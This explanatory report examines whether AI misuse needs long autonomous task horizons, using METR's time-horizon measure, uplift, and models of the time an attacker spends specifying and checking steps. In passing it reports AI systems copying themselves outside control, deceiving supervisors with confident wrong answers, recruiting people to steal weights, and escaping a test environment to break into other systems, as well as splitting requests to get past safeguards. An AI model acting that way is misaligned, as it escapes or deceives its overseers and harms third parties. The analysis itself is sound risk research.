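# Does AI misuse require long autonomous task horizons?

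## Time horizons, misuse and autonomy risk

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete without help at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Horizons have grown fast, and campaigners for slower AI development often cite that growth, but it is unclear how much horizons matter for deliberate harm. Suppose a person has a harmful aim that would take six months of work, and an AI system that can only do tasks of about an hour. The system could not carry out the plan alone, but the person could direct the work, divide it into steps of an hour or less, and get help with each. If that works well, the short horizon protects nobody, and horizons are a poor guide to misuse risk. They might still be a good guide to the danger of AI systems that do harm with no person directing them, since nobody would be there to divide the work.

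### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025. It uses a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the task length is 60 minutes (the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90). The AI system then attempts each task six times without human intervention.

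Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the fall. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write out the original version. If *p(t)* is the chance that a system succeeds at a task of human length *t*, then

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α reflects how capable the system is, and β is the amount the log-odds drop each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is the task length that makes the right side zero, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

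For an invented system with α = 4.2 and β = 0.7, and with *t* in minutes, the curve gives these chances:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance that the AI system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 20% |
| about 17 hours | 6% |

This system's time horizon is 64 minutes at a 50% success rate and 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, so a horizon quoted without its success rate means very little.

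A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, so an agent may succeed reliably on some tasks of that length and fail reliably on others. METR looked at how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

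METR published its latest figures in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's update also added much longer tasks, which were needed because METR had already warned that its previous set gave unreliable readings above 16 hours.

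METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so the six-month plan from the opening comes to about 1,000 hours, and a 40-hour working week is 4% of that. Getting from 40 hours to 1,000 takes a little over four and a half doublings, or about 17 months at the current pace. On a naive reading, which there are several reasons to doubt, an AI system could have even odds of doing all six months of work unattended by the middle of 2028.

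### Task length, running time and number of tasks

A "40-hour horizon" refers to the time a skilled person would need for a task, not how long an AI system would work on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several rounds. An agent can therefore finish a 40-hour task in much less time.

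An AI system can run for days on tasks that would each take a person ten minutes or less. METR counts solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching a huge amount of text for a few items is similar, because many people, or many copies of the system, could each search part of it. METR calls a task "long" only if it can't be divided so easily, such as debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

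Parts of the person's six-month plan may consist of many small, unrelated jobs, which don't add up to a long task in METR's sense. Other parts may be more like the debugging example. The horizon an AI system needs to help with a plan therefore depends on how much each step relies on what happened in earlier steps, so the plan's total length isn't enough to determine it.

### What the number leaves out

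In January 2026 a METR researcher, one of the original paper's main authors, published a list of cautions about the measure, including its imprecision. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher said they had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Much of that width comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection the same month from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had timed human completions, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of the older GPT-4 by 57%. Uncertainty grew as models improved. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that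 the next Claude Opus model had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November tasks extend the range, but Faisal notes that their human times are also mostly estimates.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, in Nguyen and Fithian's refitted model, the difficulty of tasks for AI systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,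 though both are tenfold increases.

An error of a factor of two in the horizon matters little for misuse, because both 20 and 80 hours are far short of six months and far longer than most steps a person might hand over. The differences between kinds of work are a bigger problem. The METR researcher's list puts horizons for mathematics close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen 40 to 100 times lower. One 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Horizons for software tasks therefore can't be used to predict how AI would perform on a harmful project that needs hands, equipment or the cooperation of strangers.

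Even within software, real work is messier than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from benchmarks. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam, an investor and writer, derived the benchmark horizons by converting a general index of AI ability into METR's units, so the ratios don't test METR's direct measurements. Still, I would expect some of such a large gap to remain in a better comparison. The direction also makes sense, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear definition of success.

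The caution most relevant to the person with the six-month plan is about human help. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human. They measure how an AI system performs when a person gives it a well-specified job and leaves it to work alone, not when a person breaks up a project and checks the pieces. The January list gives the example of a three-year horizon, which could mean that the system can replace a human on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. Results on METR's tasks don't show which is true.

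### Misuse, uplift and autonomy risk

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. The definition depends on the person's intent and sets no threshold for the system's capability, so it covers someone who asks a chatbot a single question as well as someone who sets a large team of AI agents to work.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses a slightly narrower definition, which requires that the user instruct the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of work.) That definition suits a company trying to stop its customers from doing harm, but it leaves out a developer or government that uses its own system to cause harm. This report counts those cases as misuse too.

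Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the remedies differ. In misuse, that actor is the user, and a developer can refuse requests, monitor use and restrict access. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes are a separate category, where the system does not know that its actions will cause harm.

An AI system's contribution to misuse is its uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with its help than with other available tools alone. Suppose 20 in 100 people could complete a difficult project with a search engine and textbooks, and 30 in 100 could do it with an AI system as well. The uplift is 10 percentage points. If better textbooks raise the first number to 28 and the second stays at 30, the uplift shrinks to 2 points even though the AI system has not changed. Uplift also depends on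 the person. An answer that saves a novice (a person without training in the field) weeks of confusion may not help an expert. But novices are also less able to spot subtle errors, which can make an answer useless to them.

A time horizon can't be converted into uplift without further data. For legitimate research, the METR researcher says, one would need to know how long a person spends writing instructions, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the work by hand, for tasks of various lengths and systems with various horizons. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that people can hand over, because a more capable system may need half as many interventions, but its failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to sort out. The same applies to harmful projects. Developers still need a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which they tighten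 safeguards, and it is tempting to use whichever number is available.

Autonomy risk is harm from an AI system that carries out substantial work without a person directing or correcting it. When METR assessed one of OpenAI's coding models, it considered two such risks: AI systems taking over AI research and development, and "rogue replication", in which a system copies itself and keeps itself running outside anyone's control. Both can happen before a developer releases the model, so neither requires an outside user, let alone a malicious one.

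It would be natural to treat misuse and autonomy risk as opposites, but they answer different questions. Misuse is about who intends the harm. Autonomy risk is mostly about who sustains the work, meaning who keeps track of what has been tried, notices that something has gone wrong and decides what to do next. A person who sets each step, or checks results before the next step begins, is supervising. If nobody checks or corrects anything between the start and the end, the work is unattended. Putting the two questions together gives four combinations:

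| | A person sustains the work (supervised) | The AI system sustains the work (unattended) |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intends the harm** | Misuse with help step by step: a fraudster asks a chatbot to draft each letter, reads the replies and decides what to do next | Delegated attack: a person names a target, and an AI agent does the rest |
| **No person intends the harm** | Harm that gets past a supervisor: an engineer approves an AI system's faulty change to the software that runs a power grid | Autonomy risk: an AI agent copies itself onto machines that its developer does not control |

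METR's tests all belong in the right-hand column because the AI system works alone on each task. A horizon therefore measures roughly the right ability for delegated attacks and autonomy risk, subject to the limits above. In the left-hand column, it gives only an idea of how large a step the person can hand over. Delegated attacks are misuse, but they depend on the same ability to keep working alone that makes autonomy risk possible, so the argument that misuse needs no long horizon applies mainly to the top-left cell.

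The bottom-left cell is easy to overlook. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong. A misaligned system can therefore cause harm through short answers, even under supervision.

Real cases won't always fit in one cell. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which combines misuse with misalignment. Supervision also ranges from directing each step to leaving the agent alone. If someone checks on an agent once a day, it must handle by itself whatever comes up between checks.

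## The argument that misuse needs no long horizon

The case for saying that a short-horizon AI system can be dangerous in the wrong hands rests on three premises:

1. The attacker keeps the goal, chooses each next step and corrects errors.
2. The project contains at least one part that is short for the AI system and hard for the attacker.
3. Help with that part makes the harm likelier, worse or more frequent.

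A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, so a task can be short for the AI system and hard for the attacker. A question that an expert answers in ten minutes is a ten-minute task, even if a novice would spend three weeks on it or never find the answer. A one-hour horizon therefore covers many tasks that most people can't do at all.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) illustrates this argument with an AI system that takes the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. But an expert might be able to guide a novice remotely by answering questions and looking at pictures and video of the work. If an AI system could do the same, any determined user would have such an adviser. Karnofsky imagines a user with a college education but no deep expertise,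 who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. If the advice gave that person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%, developers would need much stronger safeguards.

The project in this scenario takes six months, but the AI system only answers questions as they come up. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) treats the danger as separate from long unattended work. It lists advising a non-expert on such a weapon and automating AI research as different abilities, either of which could call for stronger safeguards.

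### An amateur rebuilds an engine

Suppose an amateur spends a winter of weekends rebuilding a car engine. *How to rebuild your engine*, a guide from the Australian car magazine Street Machine, says even a novice can do this at home with time and patience. The amateur takes the engine apart, cleans and measures it, orders parts and puts it back together. A chatbot explains terms in the service manual, uses a list of measurements to work out which bearings to buy, and suggests causes for a strange noise. Each answer would take an experienced mechanic a few minutes.

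The amateur keeps track of the project and notices when something goes wrong, so the chatbot doesn't have to. Street Machine recommends keeping a notebook of measurements and turning the engine over a few times before closing it up, since a tight spot is easy to correct at that stage. Mistakes that slip through can still be fixed. EngineLabs describes an owner who forgot to install the oil pump bolts, which caused a massive leak, and had to take the engine out again.

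CorvetteBlogger's *This C6 Z06 Was Going Bonkers Until the Owner Asked ChatGPT* (2025) describes a YouTuber who bought a damaged Corvette and set out to rebuild its engine with new parts. The car still stalled and smelled of fuel. ChatGPT guided the owner through the engine's fuel and airflow settings and helped create a revised set. The first revision greatly improved the car, later ones changed little, and the owner planned to have a professional finish the job. ChatGPT contributed a small part of the work, at the point where the owner was stuck.

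A chatbot also can't do some of the work. Street Machine calls machining the engine block a specialised trade, and an amateur with badly worn cylinders has to pay a workshop to do it. An attacker who needs similar physical work may not find anyone to hire.

### When one answer or one recording is enough

Some AI misuse takes only a short task. For example, an employee gets a call from someone who sounds like the company's chief executive and asks for an urgent payment. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that a single credible request of this kind can move funds or change a supplier's bank details. The employee has trouble checking the request under time pressure. Citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, ASIS, an association for security professionals, reports that many tools for making fake audio and video are cheap or free and need no technical expertise.

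The fraudster still needs a victim, a story and an account to receive the money. But the AI system's part takes only minutes, which leaves little work to split up. Its time horizon also doesn't matter, since a tool that imitates voices might fail every one of METR's tasks and still do everything the fraudster needs from it.

### Projects that resist splitting

The engine owner can divide the job because an engine can be taken apart. In other projects, the hard part is making the pieces fit together, so help with each piece may be of little use.

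Cotra argues that longer tasks are easier to split up. A typical one-hour task, such as debugging one failing test, is nearly impossible to divide because each action depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task is a little easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long task is fairly easy to break up, and people nearly always divide work that takes years. By this reasoning, a six-month project should split well, but Cotra adds that dividing it so cleanly that people with no view of the whole could carry it out might take two months.

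Dividing a project into short tasks causes serious problems if the workers never see the whole project. The attacker in this argument does see it and can choose each step after seeing the result of the last, so a rough division is enough. METR compares the AI agents in its tests to a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project, but an attacker who writes each request can supply much of the missing background.

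Anthropic (2026) has published some evidence on how AI systems perform when people steer them. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours on METR's tests. In Anthropic's usage data, the model's success rate fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours of human work when customers, mostly businesses, used it through their own software, and at about 19 hours in ordinary chats.

Anthropic points out that chat users can break a complex task into steps and help the model correct course, but also that they bring tasks they expect to work, which would raise the figure even if splitting did nothing. Claude also produced the success ratings and the estimates of human time. For these reasons, the ratio of 19 to 2 doesn't measure the benefit of splitting. The gap between chats and business software is in the direction the argument predicts, and it is a little more informative because businesses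 also choose tasks they expect to work.

One reason that steering might help is that it stops errors from building up. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* accepts accumulated errors as part of the explanation for failures on long tasks, with the caveat that the rate at which AI agents fail actually goes down as a task goes on. Suppose a project has 20 steps, an AI system gets each one right 90% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins everything. If a person checks each step and allows up to three attempts, the chance of success depends heavily on how many errors that person notices:

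| Who checks the steps | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 12% |
| A person who notices half of the errors | 34% |
| A person who notices every error | 98% |

These figures are based on the assumption that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is generous, because an AI system that lacks some piece of knowledge will tend to fail the same way again. The figures also leave out the time the attacker spends checking, which can be substantial.

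Some projects will contain a long part that nobody can divide. *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term*, a 2025 forum post, assumed that an AI system would need a horizon of at least a work-year, or 2,000 hours, to cause a catastrophe. The post covers only AI systems acting by themselves and explicitly excludes misuse, but one reply to it applies to both. The commenter noted that AI systems can already write a billion words of fiction, which would take a person more than a year, so the horizon a project requires depends on the longest part that can't be broken up.

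The time horizon that misuse requires depends on the longest part of the task that the attacker can neither split up nor do alone. If that part would take a skilled person 60 hours, a system that can reliably do only one-hour tasks won't get the attacker through it, however much it helps elsewhere. Written records can sometimes shorten such a part. For example, engine components have to fit one another, and according to Street Machine, a badly chosen set can leave an engine that won't turn a full rotation. But the owner can check a set against recorded measurements, which turns a problem about the whole engine into several short ones. This won't work when the necessary understanding is hard to write down.

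### Knowing what to ask

An attacker also has to ask for the right help, and that can take expertise. The owner who forgot the oil pump bolts is unlikely to have asked a chatbot about them. The leak revealed that mistake, but in other projects an error may not show until the end.

Novices also have trouble checking the answers. METR notes that when reliability is critical and the results are hard to check, some tasks are worth handing to an AI system only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. The invented system from the previous section has a horizon of 64 minutes at 50% success. On the same curve, it reaches 98% only on tasks shorter than about a minute and a half. METR's researchers warn that little can be concluded from their data about such high success rates, so the calculation is only illustrative. Still, someone who can't check the output may get far less from a system than its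 50% horizon suggests.

But a novice who doesn't know what to ask can describe the goal, report what has happened so far, send a picture and ask, "What should I do next?" The Corvette's owner started with a car that ran badly, and ChatGPT guided them through the settings. Karnofsky worries about interactive advice for the same reason, since an adviser who sees the work can raise problems that the novice wouldn't have thought of.

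People may also get better at using AI with practice. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that longer-term users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get successful answers. Part of this may be selection, since people who get poor answers are more likely to stop using it. Being good at using a chatbot also doesn't enable someone to recognise a wrong answer about an unfamiliar subject.

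Many attackers aren't novices. Someone who can do most of a project but is stuck on one part can probably ask the right question and tell whether the answer worked. Someone who can already do the whole project has less to gain, so people with partial expertise may benefit most from short answers.

Attackers' skill also came up when experts considered how much AI would help at each stage of a cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). One argument against a strong benefit at one stage was that AI probably wouldn't go beyond what skilled people can already do there. Another argument was that less sophisticated criminal groups would gain more than others. The case for a strong benefit at that stage assumed an AI system that could automate hours of human work, much of it trial and error. A system limited to tasks of a few minutes wouldn't help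 much with that, so the horizon can matter at one stage even if the project splits well.

### What short answers add to a search engine

Even good answers to the right questions may not change much, since uplift counts only what they add to search engines and textbooks.

A manual is less useful to a beginner than it looks. A home mechanic writing for Art of Manliness started a repair with a popular manual and soon reached instructions to remove parts, with no explanation of how. A chatbot could have filled in the missing steps and answered questions about that particular car. Instead, the mechanic found online that some professional repair databases sell temporary access to amateurs. AI help would have saved the mechanic time and some discouragement, and perhaps nothing more, but the same discouragement might have led a different person to give up.

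Whether saving that time matters depends on what other obstacles the attacker faces. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's skills, money, equipment and access to the rungs of a ladder, with a gate at the top where the harm becomes feasible. AI help can supply missing rungs. It becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, and that depends on what the attacker already has. For example, an attacker who gets an explanation of uranium enrichment still needs centrifuges.

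Suppose an attacker has to get past three independent barriers, with a 10% chance at one and a 50% chance at each of the others. The chance of passing all three is 2.5%. If AI help raises the 10% chance to 50%, the overall chance becomes 12.5%, five times as high. If it instead raises one of the 50% chances to 60%, the overall chance only reaches 3%. And if one barrier is impassable because the attacker can't get an essential material, no improvement elsewhere helps. Karnofsky accepts this point, saying that sufficient restrictions on key materials and technologies might make chemical or biological weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice.

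The evidence on the size of the benefit is mixed. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) tested models from early 2025 as assistants to attackers. The models usually complied with requests but were only moderately accurate, and the paper rated the risk as moderate because the help gave attackers little practical advantage. Today's models are much stronger. In biology, CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing multi-stage work.

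An attacker can also do more harm by making more attacks, even if no single attack is more effective. If a forged call succeeds 1% of the time, a fraudster who makes 10 calls can expect 0.1 successes. If cheap tools let the fraudster make 200 calls with the same effort, the expected number is 2. Each call is still a short task, and the AI system's horizon hasn't changed.

### Splitting to fit and splitting to hide

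The engine owner splits the work because no chatbot could do all of it. An attacker may also split up work to hide its purpose, because an AI system that would refuse the whole project may help with pieces that look harmless by themselves.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse a combination of models even when each is safe on its own, though the models they tested are now several generations old. The weakness remains. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the international report found that users could still get harmful output by dividing requests into smaller steps.

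As AI systems learn to do longer tasks, attackers have less need to split work to fit the systems' abilities. But they would still have reason to hide a harmful project's purpose, because even a system able to do six months of work would refuse the project if it recognised the harm and its safeguards worked. In that case, the safeguards are the obstacle, and a time horizon doesn't measure how good they are.

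### Not necessary and not relevant are different claims

If the three premises hold for even one serious kind of harm, dangerous misuse doesn't require a long horizon. Horizons may still affect how much misuse there will be. The amateur can rebuild an engine with a chatbot that answers short questions. With an assistant that could do a whole weekend's work, the amateur would finish sooner, and other people who would never have started might try. The argument doesn't settle how much a longer horizon would add, which depends partly on how much work the attacker must do to supervise the AI.

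A longer horizon also suggests better short answers. If the invented system's horizon doubles from 64 to 128 minutes and its curve keeps the same slope, its success rate on 16-minute tasks rises from 80% to 89%, and its failure rate on 4-minute tasks falls from 6% to 3%. An attacker who asks only short questions would notice the improvement. However, a longer horizon on software tasks is only weak evidence of better advice on laboratory work.

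The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, distinguished AI help with the steps of a cyberattack from attacks delegated to AI. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the report found that AI systems could help at several stages of an attack but couldn't reliably carry out a long one without people. The second finding soon became outdated. CSIS describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI in July, in which models undergoing a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. But the February report had already identified AI help as useful to attackers, even though it concluded that long attacks still needed a human.

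## What splitting costs the attacker

A person who uses short answers from an AI system to complete a long project still has to write every request and check every result. If that took as long as doing the project without AI, a short task horizon would stop anyone who mainly lacked time. A simple model gives a rough idea of how long this supervision takes and what happens when the person can't check the results.

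### Counting the hours

Suppose a project has *n* steps. The person spends *s* hours specifying each step and *c* hours checking each result, and the AI system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt. When an attempt fails, the person tells the system to try again.

Let *A* be the average number of attempts per step. There is always one attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the person is back at the start with another *A* attempts to expect. So

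$$A = 1+(1-p)A, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad A=\frac{1}{p}$$

At an 80% success rate a step takes 1.25 attempts on average, and at 50% it takes 2. The person specifies the step once and checks every attempt, so

$$\text{expected human time}=n\left(s+\frac{c}{p}\right)$$

This assumes that the person notices every failure and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. It also assumes that the person can reuse a request after a failure and loses no time waiting for the system.

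*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, does nearly the same calculation with real data. It compares AI systems with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. In its version of the calculation, the professional tries the system several times and does the task by hand if no output is satisfactory. As the number of allowed retries grows, the time per task approaches the sum of the system's running time and the checking time, divided by *p*.

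On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check an AI attempt. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the experts, but graders preferred its result only 39% of the time. With checks and retries included, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.39 times. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, and an expert who kept retrying it would have worked less than half as fast as one who worked alone. Using a model saves time only if *p* is greater than the checking time divided by the time the expert would need alone, which is about 27% here.

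At a 12.5% success rate, a step takes eight attempts on average. That wastes an expert's time, but it may be worthwhile for an attacker who could never have produced the result alone and can recognise it. For example, a person who can't write a program may still be able to see whether it works.

### A 160-hour software project

Take a harmless project, a stock-control program for a chain of bookshops that would take a skilled programmer 160 hours, or four working weeks. All the figures in this example are invented. The programmer splits the work into 160 one-hour steps, specifies each in 6 minutes (*s* = 0.1) and checks each attempt in about 10 minutes (*c* = 0.16). The system succeeds 80% of the time. The programmer's total is

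$$160\times\left(0.1+\frac{0.16}{0.8}\right)=48\text{ hours}$$

A more capable system might allow ten sixteen-hour steps. If each takes half an hour to specify and an hour to check, and the system succeeds half the time, the total is

$$10\times\left(0.5+\frac{1}{0.5}\right)=25\text{ hours}$$

A system that is reliable only on one-hour steps saves the programmer 112 hours. That is about five-sixths of the 135 hours saved by a system that is reliable on sixteen-hour steps.

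The success rates in the example correspond to horizons of 4 and 16 hours if the curve has the same slope as the invented one in the first section, where an 80% horizon is a quarter as long as a 50% horizon. METR found a similar slope in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. The table below uses the first section's slope to extend the example to other horizons, and adds four-hour steps that take 13 minutes to specify and 24 minutes to check.

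| 50% horizon | Programmer's hours with one-hour steps | With four-hour steps | With sixteen-hour steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 67 | 90 | 179 |
| 4 hours | 48 | 41 | 56 |
| 16 hours | 43 | 29 | 25 |
| 64 hours | 42 | 26 | 17 |

A programmer who picks the best step length needs 67 hours with a 1-hour horizon, 41 with a 4-hour horizon, 25 with a 16-hour horizon and 17 with a 64-hour horizon. The 1-hour system saves 93 hours, and each fourfold increase in the horizon saves less than the one before. A programmer who sticks to one-hour steps gains almost nothing beyond a 4-hour horizon, because failures are then rare and nearly all the remaining time goes on writing requests and checking good results.

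Real savings could easily be smaller, because the example assumes that long pieces of work take less checking per hour than short ones. If checking a sixteen-hour step took sixteen times as long as checking a one-hour step, the programmer would spend 56 hours on the ten long steps, more than on the 160 short ones. METR similarly cautions that doubling the horizon doesn't double automation. In the GDPval data, checking took 27% as long as doing the task, compared with 16% for the one-hour steps in the example and 6% for the sixteen-hour ones.

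Success rates also vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures from OpenAI, where agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). By the formula, the person would make about 1.3 checks per successful training-run task and 4 per successful inference task.

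A successful attempt may also include some human steering. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. For some work, retries don't help. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had AI systems design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. As *p* approaches zero, *c/p* grows without limit, and the person has to do the step or find a way around it.

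### What happens without checks

If nobody checks anything, every step has to succeed the first time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treats a long task as a chain of independent subtasks, so that the chances multiply and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. For the bookshop program with an 80% success rate per step, the chance that all 160 steps succeed is

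$$0.8^{160}\approx 3\times10^{-16}$$

or about 3 in 10 million billion. Even at 99% per step, the chance is only 20%. For an even chance of finishing, each step needs a success rate of 99.6%.

If a programmer notices every failure, the 80% system finishes the program after about 200 attempts. With this checking, the system only has to complete each step eventually, rather than get through the whole chain without a failure, so a lower success rate only means more retries.

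Ord's original estimate of 3 in 10 million billion is too low for a single long run, because agents notice and repair some of their own mistakes. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the rate falls during a task. On the revised curve, a system that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete about 1% of 160-hour tasks, and on METR's curve about 2%. Both success rates are still far too low for an attacker who needs the project to work.

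Splitting a project improves these odds only through the checks between steps. On METR's curve, the same system completes about 20% of sixteen-hour tasks in a single run, but without checks, sixteen separate one-hour runs would all succeed less than 3% of the time.

### When the attacker can't check

Now suppose the person notices only a share *d* of the failures and accepts everything else. On each attempt, they accept a correct result with probability *p* and a faulty one with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The odds that an accepted result is correct are therefore

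$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1}{1-d}$$

A person who notices 90% of failures multiplies the system's odds of success by 10, one who notices 99% multiplies them by 100, and one who notices none leaves them unchanged.

For an even chance that all 160 accepted results are correct, the odds that each one is correct must be about 230 to 1. The next table gives the success rate the AI system needs on one-hour steps and the corresponding 50% horizon. It uses METR's curve, with the same slope as before, and Ord's revised curve, with the shape Ord reports for most AI agents.

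| Share of failures that the person notices | Success rate needed per step | Horizon needed, METR's curve | Horizon needed, Ord's revised curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | about 220 hours | about 4,700 hours |
| 50% | 99.1% | 110 hours | about 1,500 hours |
| 90% | 96% | 22 hours | 105 hours |
| 99% | 70% | 2.3 hours | 3 hours |
| 99.9% | 19% | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |

The horizon an attacker needs depends heavily on how well they can check the system's work. A novice who notices no failures needs a system with a horizon longer than the whole project. Even if the novice writes every request and reads every answer, the system is effectively working unattended. The novice would also spend about 42 hours on the project, nearly as long as the expert programmer's 48.

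Someone who notices 99.9% of failures could in principle finish the program with a system whose time horizon is 14 minutes. It would take them about 150 hours, so a skilled programmer would gain almost nothing, but a person who could test the program thoroughly and not write it would gain a great deal.

The two curves agree at the bottom of the table and differ by a factor of about 20 at the top. METR's tests provide too little data on very high success rates to show which curve is more accurate, and Ord calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain". The horizon that would make a long project feasible for a novice is therefore much harder to estimate than the horizon an expert needs.

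Poor checking does the most damage in projects that need many correct answers. An attacker who needs the AI system for only one step, such as imitating a voice, has a chance *p* of success even with no ability to check the output.

### How well people check

Skilled people often miss AI errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts got it right only 60% of the time but took 26.2 minutes.

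AI saved the consultants 11.5 minutes but raised their error rate by 24.5 percentage points, so it was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer later took them less than 47 minutes (11.5 / 0.245), a little more than the whole task took without AI. Newer models than GPT-4 would probably get this task right, but failing to notice errors, as the consultants did, would still matter on tasks that are too hard for current systems. An attacker who finds an error months later may lose far more than 47 minutes.

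Checking also gets harder as it gets more thorough. In a model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, people catch more errors with more effort, but with diminishing returns. One common version of their formula is

$$d=1-e^{-\alpha e}$$

where *e* is effort and α is the person's skill at checking. Going from 90% of errors to 99% takes as much extra effort as getting to 90% did, and a person with half the skill needs twice the effort throughout. The model also has sharp thresholds, so a slightly worse checker may rationally stop checking altogether.

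Huang and colleagues had employees in mind, whose employers bear part of the loss from mistakes. An attacker bears the whole loss from a failed project and so has more reason to check, but that motivation doesn't help much if α is close to zero.

Better tools can make checking easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People found the agent's record of its actions cumbersome to review, and a new interface cut the time they spent finding errors, which lowers *c* in the formula. An interface that helped people notice more errors would also raise *d*, which matters more to a novice.

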